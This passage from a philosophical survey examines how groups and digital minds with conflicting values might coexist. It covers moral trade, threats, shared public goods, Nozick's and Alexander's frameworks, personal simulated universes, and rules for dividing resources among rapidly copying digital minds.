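All these proposals leave room for people to agree later, even if only about a little. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) instead favors planning for permanent disagreement. The title comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a large patchwork quilt rather than to getting a clearer view of some deep truth. Each community is a patch with its own norms, and the stitches are conventions, courts and negotiation.

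Leibo and colleagues reject what they call the axiom of rational convergence, the claim that rational agents with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and free from bias and coercion, will eventually agree on a single correct set of beliefs, values or plans. They name Yudkowsky's proposal as an example of work that relies on it. This is not quite fair, because he thought it unlikely that everyone would arrive at one moral theory, and he wanted the AI to stop if people's wishes did not cohere. His proposal is more open to their objection that such a procedure gives the wishes people would have under ideal conditions authority over their actual wishes, and can treat anyone who dissents as merely mistaken.

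Leibo and colleagues suspect that the axiom of convergence is independent of the rest of ethics and AI safety, as Euclid's parallel postulate is independent of his other axioms. Mathematicians proved the postulate independent by describing a consistent geometry in which it fails but the other axioms hold. To do the same for convergence, someone would have to list the other commitments of ethics and show that they are consistent with both eventual agreement and permanent disagreement. Leibo and colleagues do not attempt this.

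The working rules of a shared society are plausibly independent of whether ideal reasoners would converge, but some theories of what makes those rules right are not. Minds with quite different aims have reason to keep rules against theft and broken promises, so those rules don't require convergence or rule it out. Moral realism by itself is also compatible with either outcome, because there could be a moral truth that some ideal reasoners never find. Smith's 1994 theory, however, tied moral facts to desires that all fully rational people would share, so anyone who accepts it and believes in moral facts must also accept convergence. Street's theory allows for a perfectly coherent Caligula, so anyone who accepts it must reject convergence.

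The comparison with geometry is also imperfect, because a mathematician can choose to study a plane or a sphere, whereas whether well-informed minds will agree is a fact about those minds. Leibo and colleagues partly accept this when they say that convergence is something to study empirically, and they add that some disagreements persist despite education, information and time to think. People can still choose which assumption to plan on, and planning for disagreement seems safer. If everyone agreed in the end, little would be lost by having built good courts, whereas a government that counted on agreement and did not get it might try to force it. People with linear views would still lose a lot under a permanent compromise if only a narrow range of futures contains most of the possible value.

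Leibo and colleagues go further and largely give up the distinction between fact and opinion. They argue that communities have different norms about what counts as evidence, such as experiments, sacred texts or the advice of elders, and that no question is sure to lead to agreement. But they also say that better information can resolve some disagreements and not others, which restores much of the distinction. The neighbours need it because, if Daniel's copies suffer during power cuts, Ruth is wrong to think that they feel nothing, whatever her community accepts as evidence.

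### When patches conflict

Leibo and colleagues treat conflicts between patches as normal. A religious baker may refuse to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, and an environmental group may seek laws that bind companies with other priorities. They want institutions to manage such disputes without violence, which does not require everyone to approve of the result. People obey a ruling because they consider the court legitimate, because the state will make them, because the system benefits them, or out of habit. They recommend AI systems that use information about their context, let communities shape their behaviour, keep learning from approval and disapproval, and are governed by many overlapping authorities instead of one.

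Leibo and colleagues' quilt metaphor describes how societies often do hold together, but it gives a judge little help in deciding a case. One of their examples is the US federal government enforcing school desegregation after the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregation. Local white majorities had their own norms, and the government overrode them. Most people now think the government was right because segregation was wrong. Leibo and colleagues can say that the court had legitimacy and that lasting injustice breeds conflict. They deny that anything goes, and would defend certain procedures and the condemnation of war crimes as principles that particular political systems developed to protect coexistence. A community that never accepted those principles would want a further reason to obey them, but on this view others could only persuade it, bargain with it or force it.

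Arrangements for coexistence also work best when no community is much more powerful than the others. Leibo and colleagues therefore want many centres of power that can monitor and punish one another so that none can dominate. But a community of digital minds could double its population within hours, long before the others had agreed on a response.

A patch can be terrible without causing any conflict. Suppose one community creates millions of digital minds that suffer constantly and are designed never to complain. The community trades honestly, keeps to its energy quota and leaves its neighbours alone, so institutions that respond to disputes would have no reason to act. Ruth could object on the minds' behalf, but the owners would have no reason to listen unless she could take them to a court they recognised or offer them something they wanted more.

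## Models of trade and threats between groups with different values

If Ruth cannot persuade the owners of the suffering minds or take them to court, she might pay them to stop. Because she thinks the suffering matters a great deal and they think it doesn't matter at all, a price that seems low to her could seem generous to them. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines moral trade as any trade that is possible because the parties have different moral views. In the purest cases, both sides accept the exchange because each thinks it makes the world better.

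In Ord's main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals. Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty but eats meat because it is convenient. They agree that Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty and Paul will stop eating meat. Neither changes the other's mind, but Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering, and Paul gets several hundred dollars a year for the poor by giving up something he didn't care much about.

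People can trade even when they want opposite things. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. The two donations would largely cancel out, so both prefer to send the combined $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both like. The trade can still be worthwhile if each thinks their own campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each then sees the two donations as worth a net $500 to their own cause, so they should still trade if a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their campaign.

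Ord compares every possible deal with what both people would do without one. A voluntary trade must leave neither person worse off than this baseline by their own moral view, and at least one better off. Sometimes no simple deal meets this test. For example, two people might achieve more by spending a Sunday working together on one project, though each would rather work alone than join the other's project. They could toss a coin to choose the project, or work on one person's project while that person gives some money to a charity the other prefers.

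### Trust and contracts

Victoria cannot watch what Paul eats, and Paul cannot see where Victoria's money goes. Friends may trust each other. Strangers could ask for receipts once a year and end the deal if somebody cheats, or each could leave a deposit with a third party and lose it for cheating. Ord notes that such penalties matter most when dealing with strict consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results. If a consequentialist could cheat undetected and do more good with the money elsewhere, then under most versions of the theory she should cheat. Someone who thinks breaking a promise is always wrong would be a safer partner.

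It is harder to know what would have happened without the deal. Paul might have been about to give up meat anyway, in which case Victoria has gained nothing from the deal. Contract law is little help, because the question is about something that never happened, and even Paul may not know the answer. The problem gets worse the longer a deal lasts, and a bargain between posthumans might last for millions of years.

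A person could also exploit this uncertainty. Someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat so that others will pay him to stop. Ord doubts that this would make moral trade harmful overall, since people would stop offering deals that they believed did more harm than good. That is less reassuring if the seller can make digital minds, because a community that noticed Ruth's offer could create another million suffering minds overnight and ask for more money.

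There have been few organised moral trades so far. In the 2000 US presidential election, websites matched Ralph Nader supporters in closely contested states with Al Gore supporters in safe ones so that they could swap votes. The swaps gave Gore votes where they might decide the result and still moved Nader towards the 5% he needed for federal funding. A court later ruled that such swaps were legal if people made them honestly and no money changed hands. In 2012 a site called Repledge planned to match donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before making any trades, probably because of unresolved legal questions.

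Forethought expects superintelligent AI to remove many of these obstacles. It could write contracts that nobody can break, and vast numbers of AI delegates could search for deals that humans would never notice. This would do more to prevent cheating than to establish what Paul would otherwise have done. An AI might be able to predict that, but both sides would have to trust the prediction.

### When one side is easy to satisfy

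The gains from trade can be enormous when one side wants much less than the other. Suppose that group A has a bounded view and reaches its maximum with 1% of all resources. Group B has a linear view, so the value it achieves is proportional to its share. A starts with 90% and B with 10%. On a scale where 1 is the most each group could achieve, a trade could have these results:

| | A's share | Value to A | B's share | Value to B |
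|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trade | 90% | 1 | 10% | 0.10 |
| After the trade | 1% | 1 | 99% | 0.99 |

A gives up 89% of all resources and loses nothing it values, because it had no use for more than 1%. B achieves almost ten times as much as before.

But A gains nothing either, so B would have to offer it something more. The example leaves out several things A might want. Forethought points out that groups can care about where their resources are, how soon they get them and how much risk they take. B might offer A stars close to home in exchange for distant galaxies, let A have its share first, or accept the risk that aliens have already settled some of the galaxies. A might also want a promise that nobody in B's 99% will torture anyone.

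In Forethought's example of such a trade, most people want a pleasant, familiar kind of paradise, and a minority of total utilitarians want as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the minority every other galaxy within reach. There are about 20 billion of those, so the utilitarians would lose almost nothing, and people who wanted to stay on Earth could do so.

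But the trade would leave A very weak. B would have 99 times as many resources, and if B values resources linearly, it would always gain a little by taking the last 1%. Shulman and Bostrom had the same worry about humans who accept a tiny share of a digital economy. A would therefore need a contract that still bound B after A gave up the power to defend itself.

The timing of the bargain matters too. People with ordinary needs may be willing today to give up distant galaxies in return for a long and comfortable life. Once they are rich enough to have that anyway, they may want as many galaxies as possible, which MacAskill and Moorhouse note would make them much harder to satisfy.

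### When both sides want everything

Suppose that both groups have linear views, each has half the resources, and neither values what the other makes. Each achieves 0.5. Exchanging similar resources cannot help them both, because whatever one gains the other loses. They can both do better only by making something they both value.

Groups with different values could agree to create what Forethought calls a hybrid good, which both groups value. For example, if one group cares only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom, they could create beings who are both blissful and wise. Suppose these beings achieve 80% as much bliss as the same resources could produce if bliss were the only aim, and 80% as much wisdom as if wisdom were the only aim. If the groups put all their resources into creating these beings, each would achieve 80% of its maximum, compared with 50% if they split the resources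 evenly and pursued their aims separately. Devoting everything to the hybrid good is better for both groups than an even split only if it gives each more than half of its maximum.

A hybrid that favors one group can sometimes be made acceptable to both by giving the other group some resources to use as it likes. If the hybrid gave the first group 0.9 and the second 0.45, the second would refuse to put all their resources into it. But they could put 80% into the hybrid and leave the other 20% to the second group. The first group would then achieve 0.72 and the second 0.56.

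Two views are resource-compatible if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that many pairs of linear views are resource-compatible, because each view probably has a very specific best use of resources. The hedonist and the preference theorist who ran a hospital together had this problem once they could design minds, since a mind halfway between their ideals might have seemed poor to both.

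Groups with similar views may gain least from trade, which MacAskill and Moorhouse describe as a "narcissism of small differences". Suppose Annie and Bob both care most about worship but believe in different gods, while Claudia cares most about nature. The same act of worship can't satisfy both Annie and Bob. Although they seem to have less in common with Claudia, either could reach an agreement with her more easily, perhaps by building a temple in a protected forest.

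The same is true in the earlier example of two people who want to fill the galaxies with happiness but value each other's preferred minds at only 5% of their own. If they divide the galaxies equally, each achieves 0.525, so a compromise mind has to give each of them more than that. If they valued each other's minds at 95%, the gains from trade would again be small, but only because an equal division would already give each of them 0.975.

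Without large gains from trade, the outcome for a group with a linear view depends mostly on its starting share. Few people now have values on a cosmic scale, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. But great wealth or long reflection could lead many selfish people to want unlimited resources too. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that if one person in a thousand is altruistic when bargaining takes place, altruists will make up about one in a hundred of the people with linear preferences. Those altruists would still have to agree with one another.

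### Goods that everyone values a little

Even a perfect hybrid good can at most double what two equal groups with linear views achieve. A hundredfold gain would require a hundred groups to find one good that was nearly ideal for all of them. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) suggests instead funding something that everybody values slightly.

The essay describes a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each would most like to fill it with copies of themselves, and nobody cares about anyone else's copies. They all also value a galaxy of flourishing people, but only a thousandth as much as a galaxy of their own copies. If they act separately, each gets one galaxy of copies, worth 1,000 on this scale. If they all agree to give up their copies and create flourishing people instead, there are a million galaxies that each person values at 1, for a total of 1,000,000.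 Each is then a thousand times better off by their own standards.

The gain depends on how many people share the cost. In a second model, ten billion people divide $100 trillion equally, and each values copies of themselves five billion times as much as the shared good. If they do not coordinate, they spend $4 trillion on ordinary needs, $96 trillion on copies and nothing on the shared good. If they coordinate, they spend $1 trillion on ordinary needs and $99 trillion on the shared good. A single ruler with the same tastes and all the money would spend about $400 on ordinary needs and the rest on copies.

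Each person would do best if everyone else paid for a shared good and she kept her own money. Governments deal with this problem today by collecting taxes. Forethought at first hoped that voluntary contracts could also solve it once superintelligent AI made them easy to write, but now considers the problem surprisingly hard. People might even alter their own minds to stop valuing the shared good, and then refuse to pay for it. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely under a government that can collect taxes for the goods people vote for.

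The correlated reasoning that might link distant civilisations could also remove the temptation not to pay. If someone kept her money, that would be evidence that everyone who reasons like her was keeping theirs too. Even a dictator might then have reason to contribute. But a government could not rely on its citizens to reason this way.

This is one of the more hopeful models of compromise, because it requires only a small overlap in values rather than the near-complete agreement that MacAskill and Moorhouse think unlikely. But Ruth and the designed mind might have no overlap at all. The result also depends on people's preferences. If they always spent a fixed fraction of their income on the shared good, lowering its price would not make them spend more. Something that everyone values may also not be worth having, and Forethought mentions sadism and nothingness as possible shared aims.

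### How power and voting can prevent trade

Nobody can bargain for a view unless someone who holds it has something to offer. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider views held by as few as one person in a million, or about 8,000 people today. A ruling group of a hundred people chosen at random would have about a one in 10,000 chance of including one of them.

Even if power is widely shared, a majority can forbid whatever a minority most wants. Most rich countries ban MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which most voters do not care for but some people value enormously. A hedonist might say that these countries have banned the best goods anyone can buy. In the example with groups A and B, if A had most of the votes and outlawed the minds that B wanted to create, B's 99% of the resources would be worth almost nothing to B. Voters might support such a ban just to show loyalty to their own side.

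Some bans are necessary, however. A society that could forbid nothing could not protect the suffering minds if their owners refused Ruth's money. But it is hard to let a majority stop real harm without letting it stop everything it finds strange, and the neighbours disagree about what counts as harm. A government strong enough to collect taxes for a shared good could probably also enforce a ban on whatever the designed mind valued most.

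### Threats

Both sides of an ordinary trade end up better off than if they had never met, but the target of a threat may not. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, and that she threatens to mistreat them unless he gives her some of his resources. Whether he complies or refuses, Bob would probably prefer a world without Alice. Differences in values make moral trade easy because each side can give the other something it hardly cares about itself, but they also let Alice harm what Bob cares about without minding the result.

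Few people have written publicly about such threats, partly because drawing attention to them might encourage them. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that they have not studied the problem closely, but they take it seriously because even a few carried-out threats could outweigh all the good in the future. Suppose that people use 99% of all resources perfectly and the other 1% to carry out threats that produce the worst possible harms. If harms and goods have equal weight, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If harms weigh 100 times as much, it is worth 0.99 − (0.01 × 100) = −0.01, which is slightly worse than extinction.

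A weight of 100 could reflect a moral view close to Pearce's, or it could reflect the practical possibility that some harms take far fewer resources to produce than the goods that would make up for them. MacAskill tentatively estimates that harms should count about four to ten times as much as goods, which would make the future in this example worth between 0.89 and 0.95. But this assumes that people use everything else perfectly. If the other 99% achieved only a tenth of its potential, that 99% would be worth 0.099, and at a weight of ten the harms would cancel all of it.

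A threat can do damage even if nobody carries it out. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could gradually lose most of their resources to people without such scruples. Giving in may also encourage further demands.

Threats could be outlawed, as most countries already do with threats to commit crimes, but it is hard to distinguish a threat from a tough bargain. Ruth might refuse to sell Daniel energy until he stops copying himself. She is bargaining if the energy is hers, but perhaps threatening him if half of it is his. The neighbours would have to agree on who owned the solar plant before they could agree on what to forbid.

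MacAskill and Moorhouse work out how likely compromise is to produce a mostly great future, meaning one worth at least half as much as the best feasible one, on different moral views:

| Moral view | With some executed threats | Without executed threats |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, net total of goods and harms, similar weights | Likely | Likely |
| Bounded, net total of goods and harms, harms much heavier | Unlikely | Likely |
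| Bounded, separate totals for goods and harms | Unlikely | Likely |
| Linear, similar weights | Unlikely unless views are unusually compatible | Unlikely unless views are unusually compatible |
| Linear, harms much heavier | Unlikely | Unlikely |

On the first two views, people subtract the harms from the goods and then apply the ceiling to what is left. On the third, the ceiling applies to the goods alone, so once the goods are close to it, adding more cannot make up for any further harm.

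The table is probably too optimistic about this third view. In *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that a paradise around one star would be mostly great. They calculate that in a civilisation spread over 10²² stars, one star's worth of harm would keep the future from being mostly great. On such a view, people would have to prevent almost all ordinary cruelty and neglect as well as threats. Those who hold the view might pay others to be kinder, but they would need to reach nearly everyone.

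### MacAskill's estimate of the future's value

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments about convergence and compromise raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and after studying them in more depth he lowered it to 5–10%. Because an expected value is an average over all possible outcomes, an estimate of 7% could mean a 7% chance of an almost perfect future and a 93% chance of one that achieves almost none of what was possible.

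The figure is a judgement, not a calculation. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future*, MacAskill calls trade among people with different values the most likely way to get close to the best future. He says this possibility is enough to raise the expected value comfortably above 1%, at least setting aside the risk of suffering on an enormous scale. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse explains that the essays leave out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because such futures are very unlikely or unimportant. If the 5–10% estimate also leaves them out, it could be much too high. For example, a 1% chance of a future five times as bad as the best one is good would lower the expected value by five percentage points.

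The estimate also depends on which moral view is right. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), MacAskill considers the paradise described earlier, limited to the solar system. On a linear view, it achieves less than one part in 10²² of what is possible, because a civilisation could spread to that many stars. MacAskill finds this hard to believe, but he thinks views on which value levels off have serious problems too, and says he isn't excited about any view.

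Someone unsure which view is right could take an average, but the result would depend on how they compared value across the views. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example with three equally likely views, on which this paradise is worth 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8. A simple average is about 0.53, which would make the paradise mostly great. That method assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on all three views. If the difference is far larger on the linear view, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think more plausible, that view dominates the average and the paradise again looks almost worthless.

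MacAskill's main practical conclusion does not require a precise figure. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and would then achieve 10% of its potential on average. Removing all extinction risk would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best possible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. If the average were 50%, the second gain would still be four times as large. This comparison covers only the room for improvement, not how easily anyone could achieve it.

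One reader in the discussion thread asks why people should aim at the best future if they will probably miss it. The reader would rather help society move reliably from worse conditions to better ones, even if it never reached the best. Someone with a linear view could answer that even a small chance of using nearly all the galaxies well is worth more than a guaranteed paradise on one planet. Ruth, who wants only the Earth, has much less reason to take that chance, but she needs the owners of the galaxies to leave it to her.

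## Proposals for different minds to coexist under divided resources

If everyone had agreed early on to divide the world and let each group run its own part, Ruth would not need to persuade the owners of the galaxies or find something to sell them. Several writers assume that people will never agree about how to live, and look for a division that everyone could accept. People would still have to agree on the boundaries and on what nobody may do even inside their own territory. Both questions get harder when minds can copy themselves and when some minds can decide what others will want.

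### Nozick's framework for utopia

The best-known scheme comes from the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, who begins the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with a thought experiment. Suppose Mei, the engineer, can create any world she likes, including its people, by imagining it. Her people have the same power, so anyone who dislikes her world can imagine another and move there. Nozick calls a world stable if nobody in it can imagine another lasting world where they would rather live. A world where Mei ruled as an absolute monarch and exploited everyone else would not be stable, because her subjects would imagine the same world without her and move there. Nozick thinks worlds would compete for members much as firms compete for workers, so each person would receive about as much as their presence was worth to the others. He does not prove that any stable worlds exist.

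Mei could cheat by imagining people whose greatest wish is to be her slaves, since they would never want to leave. Nozick therefore forbids her to give people desires or life histories that she knows will make them want above all to live in her world or to obey a particular person. She may imagine people who accept a general principle, such as equal shares for all, even if it suits her. Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, suggests the simpler safeguard of generating the population at random.

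Nozick used the rule only to repair a thought experiment. He notes that in real life, unlike in his model, nobody can create the neighbours they would like. But an engineer who designs minds can, so a posthuman society that wanted Nozick's result would have to make his rule a law.

His version for the real world is a society of many communities. People can join any community whose members accept them, help shape it, and leave when they like. He thinks nobody could describe one society that would suit Moses, Frank Sinatra, Emma Goldman, Buddha and Elizabeth Taylor. Even if there were one best society, people would be more likely to find it by trying many and abandoning those they disliked than by planning it in advance. Communities could be as illiberal as their members wished. They could ban books or require every member to share their income. A central authority would stop communities from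 invading one another, settle their disputes and protect each person's right to leave.

Nozick expects almost every utopian to accept this framework, except those who want to force their ideal on everyone. That exception covers more people than he suggests. Max More could gladly accept the framework, but Pearce wants suffering to end for all sentient life, so he would not be satisfied with one painless community among many that still allowed agony. A classical utilitarian who wants all matter to produce happiness would object to leaving Ruth a forest.

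### Alexander's archipelago

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander gives the central authority a larger role in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). He imagines a wizard who reveals a chain of empty islands and offers a free ship to any group that wants to found a colony. Conservative Christians, social justice activists and believers in free markets each settle their own island, as do people who want to lose weight and prefer to live where nobody leaves doughnuts out.

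A united government, UniGov, prevents wars and stops islands from polluting each other or broadcasting to people who don't want to listen. It pays for anyone who wants to leave their island, and will burn down the city of any community that tries to keep them. People who get a free education on a high-tax island and then move away pay extra tax. This money may go to UniGov, because a lesbian who has escaped from a Christian island should not have to support that island.

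Alexander chose communities over individuals because people's choices affect others indirectly, as tobacco advertising does. Individual choice could not preserve the relations between generations that Kass values, but a whole island of people who age and die could. Fukuyama would be harder to satisfy, since islands that allowed enhancement might become far more powerful than islands that forbade it.

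The scheme also needs empty land, which Alexander admits the real world lacks. Outer space could provide some, but a population that kept growing would eventually run out. If a community fills one island and doubles with each generation, it will need 1,024 islands after ten generations.

### Leaving, growing up and hidden cruelty

Both schemes rely on the right to leave to give community leaders a reason to treat members well. But Bader points out that people may stay because moving is too hard or because someone forces them to, so a community can keep its members without suiting them. Alexander also doubts how much the right to leave achieves. Americans can move to another state by driving there and renting a room, yet few do so for political reasons, because they have homes, families, friends and jobs.

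Nozick leaves open whether a man may leave a community that paid for his education in return for his promise to work there, and what he may take with him. Nozick also believes that a free society would let people sell themselves into slavery. If so, someone could sign away the right to leave, which would be bad for a human and much worse for a digital mind that might live for a million years. The blog post *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* discusses an objection by the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who thinks the state is a poor guardian of the right to leave, partly because its taxes could ruin communities that produce no significant surplus. Kukathas prefers anarchy, but it is unclear who would then rescue a woman whose community refused to let her go.

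A digital mind could travel to another community as fast as a signal, but only if somebody sent it. Its owner could also send one copy and keep another, which would remember asking to leave. A right to leave would therefore have to include a right to leave no copy behind. UniGov would also have to act quickly, because a one-day wait could feel like years to a fast mind.

Children cannot choose a community until they know that others exist. Nozick says someone must make sure they are told, but does not say how. Alexander would make every child attend a UniGov class about the other islands and how to reach them. The blog post *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* argues against compulsory education, because most parents mean well, trade with outsiders forces communities to teach useful skills, and a state that set the curriculum could impose its own opinions. It proposes letting people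 who received too little education as children sue their parents or community leaders once they grow up. This remedy may not help people who were never told about other communities, since they may not know about the courts either.

Neither solution would help the designed mind much. It might know all about the other islands from its first day and still want to stay and obey, because its makers chose what it wants. Any protection would have to be in place before anyone created it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a rule that people could create a sentient digital mind only if it could express its interests freely and accurately, refuse a task for good reasons, and say that it wanted to leave.

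Cruelty inside a community is the hardest test for these proposals. The owners of the millions of suffering minds described earlier cannot defend their community by saying that nobody has to join, because the minds had no choice. It would not help much if the minds said they were content. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn that informed consent cannot reliably protect even minds as capable as a human adult. Makers might design minds to consent, or one unusually obedient mind might copy itself until it formed an enormous exploited class. Bostrom and Shulman think people should avoid creating a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would be glad to exist.

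They also want society to be able to monitor privately owned computers. For example, a digital inspector could search a computer, report whether a crime was taking place, and forget everything else it had seen. This would protect trade secrets and private lives. But even if such inspections could be enforced everywhere, all the communities would have to agree on what counts as a crime. Ruth would probably include torturing digital minds. Pearce might include letting children be born capable of agony when their parents could have prevented it, in which case the inspectors would report crimes in Ruth's community too.

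### A universe for each person

*Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) proposes the most complete form of division, a separate simulated world for each person. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can combine everyone's preferences without sacrificing some people's interests, so he would keep them separate. A superintelligent AI would run each world and keep adjusting it to what its user would want on reflection. Users could enter as software, or keep their bodies while robots looked after them. A user could live as a king, a slave or an adventurer, and could undo actions they regretted. If the AI running one world failed, the damage would stay inside that world.

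This would remove many of people's reasons to interfere with one another. Kass could grow old and grieve in one world while Pearce lived in bliss in another. But all the worlds would run on computers in the same physical universe, so the neighbours would still have to share the solar plant. Yampolskiy cites Bostrom's estimate that our supercluster of galaxies has enough energy for trillions of such worlds. That seems plenty for eight billion people, but Yampolskiy also suggests that copies of a person from different stages of life could each have their own world. Daniel could then claim a thousand worlds, or one that ran a thousand times faster than Ruth's.

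Yampolskiy would have a superintelligence allocate the resources. He leaves it to future work to determine how to protect the hardware from people who want to sabotage other worlds. Whoever controlled the hardware could switch off every universe running on it. People who had escaped politics by entering a private world would depend completely on an authority outside it.

Yampolskiy describes the other inhabitants of a simulated world as philosophical zombies, which behave exactly like people but feel nothing. If he is right, a user who plays a tyrant hurts nobody. But some philosophers doubt that anything could behave like a person for a lifetime without having experiences. Bostrom and Shulman describe a similar danger with digital actors. A contented actor could harmlessly play a character in agony, as human actors do, but if it prepared by building a detailed model of the character in its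 mind, the model might suffer. If simulated inhabitants can suffer too, a private universe would give a cruel person billions of victims who cannot leave.

If the inhabitants of a simulated world feel nothing, users who want to love and be loved by someone real will be lonely, even if they do not know it. Yampolskiy would let people visit each other's worlds or share one, with a "divorce" option if they fell out, though a shared world would suit each of them less well than a private one. He also thinks users should probably forget that they are in a simulation, so that they do not come to feel that nothing outside their own minds is real. They could not then ask to leave, because they would not know there was anywhere else.

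Many people may refuse to enter a personal universe. Most philosophers in the PhilPapers survey rejected the experience machine, which Nozick invented in the same book as his framework. Yampolskiy claims that personal universes would be better for everybody except those who want other people to have less suitable worlds. That overlooks people who care about what is real. Ruth wants the forest to survive, and a simulation would not give her that even if she could never tell the difference.

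### Minds that gain more from the same resources

Even people who agree to live separately have to decide how much each group gets. In their paper on sharing the world with digital minds, Shulman and Bostrom call a mind a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. They describe nine ways in which digital minds could have this advantage:

| Advantage | How digital minds could gain more than humans |
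|---|---|
| Reproduction | With spare hardware, copies could soon outnumber humans |
| Cost of living | Computing power may cost far less than food, housing and medicine |
| Speed | A fast mind could live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year |
| Balance of feeling | Designers could leave out the boredom that wears away human pleasures |
| Range of feeling | A new kind of brain might feel bliss that no human brain can produce |
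| Cheap preferences | A mind might want only that someone press a red button once |
| Strong preferences | A mind might want things more intensely than any human does |
| Other goods | A mind could have more deep friendships and never do anything wrong |
| Size | A much smaller or larger mind might produce more wellbeing per unit of energy |

Some of these advantages matter only on particular theories of wellbeing. A hedonist would not care that a desire to press a red button is easy to satisfy, and bliss that nobody wanted would not count as a benefit on a preference theory. It is also hard to say what it means for one mind's desire to be stronger than another's. But a low cost of living matters on almost any theory, and Shulman and Bostrom think that, given the whole list, it is fairly safe to expect super-beneficiaries once technology is advanced enough.

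Daniel has reason to worry about the list too. If larger minds get less wellbeing from each unit of energy, energy does the most good in a vast number of tiny minds. If they get more, it does the most good in a few giant ones. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a coincidence if minds of human size were the most efficient. They add that much of the human brain does work, such as processing sharp images, that seems to add little to how conscious a person is. Daniel's copies have inherited that extra processing. A rule that gave energy to whoever benefited most might take it from Ruth first and from Daniel soon afterwards.

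Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide resources:

| Policy | Humans | Super-beneficiaries | How good it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | Best for an ordinary human |
| B | 0% | 100% | Best for a total utilitarian |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% | At least 90% as good as A for an ordinary human, and about 99.99% as good as B for a total utilitarian |

Suppose each side considers the other's favourite policy worthless. If they fought over everything with an even chance of winning, each could expect only half of what it wanted, which is less than it would get under policy C. Humans would do better by fighting than by accepting policy C only if they had more than a 90% chance of winning, and super-beneficiaries who thought like total utilitarians would need more than a 99.99% chance. War would also do damage, which makes the compromise more attractive still.

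Policy C, which gives humans 0.01% of output, would be terrible for them if it came too early. World output is now a little over $100 trillion a year, so their share would be less than two dollars per person a year. The economy would have to grow to 10,000 times its present size before that share equalled everything the world now produces. Ruth should therefore insist on a guaranteed minimum until then.

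People could also avoid the problem by never creating super-beneficiaries. Nicholas Agar has argued that humans have reason not to create beings whose claims would override their own. His position is easier to defend if morality is about benefiting people who exist, with no duty to create happy new ones. Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict version of that view would also give people no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations.

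### A mind that doubles every day

Suppose that 1,000 humans and one digital mind share a fixed supply of energy, with an equal share for every mind. The digital mind copies itself on the first day, and every copy does the same each day after that. After *n* days there are 2^*n* digital minds, counting the original, and together they hold 2^*n* / (1,000 + 2^*n*) of the supply:

| Day | Digital minds | Their share | Humans' share |
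|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 32 | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 97.0% | 3.0% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

For the first five days almost nothing seems to happen. By the tenth day the copies own more than half of everything, and if each has a vote, they can change the rules. This can happen even if only one mind likes copying itself and the others have done nothing wrong.

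On day ten, each copy has only 1/2,024 of the supply, about half of what the original started with. But copies can live on much less than a human can. Suppose a human needs 1/2,000 of the supply to survive and a copy needs only 1/120 as much as a human, the ratio in Shulman and Bostrom's energy example. The humans fall below what they need on day ten, while the copies can keep doubling until day 17 before they run short.

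Humans could cause the same problem more slowly. A family that doubled every 25 years would have 1,024 times as many members after 250 years. Bostrom and Shulman accept that a universal basic income would eventually require limits on reproduction anyway, and say that easy copying makes those limits necessary in the short run.

### Four remedies for copying

Shulman and Bostrom judge rules on births the same way they judge rules on votes, by asking what humans would accept for themselves. If a machine let anyone turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, societies would soon restrict births, perhaps by setting a quota or making parents set aside enough money for each child. The table shows the example on day ten under different rules, with the original again counted among the digital minds.

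| Rule | Digital minds | Each human's share | Each digital mind's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share for every mind | 1,024 | 1/2,024 | 1/2,024 |
| One share per lineage | 1,024 | 1/1,001 | 1/1,025,024 |
| At most ten minds per lineage, with equal shares | 10 | 1/1,010 | 1/1,010 |
| Endowment for each new mind | 239 | 1/1,001 | 1/239,239 |
| Half the supply reserved for humans | 1,024 | 1/2,000 | 1/2,048 |

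If each lineage, meaning an original mind and all its copies, must divide one share among its members, copying takes nothing from Ruth. But this rule doesn't protect the copies. Each of the 1,024 would have less than a quarter of the energy it needed, although it never asked to be created.

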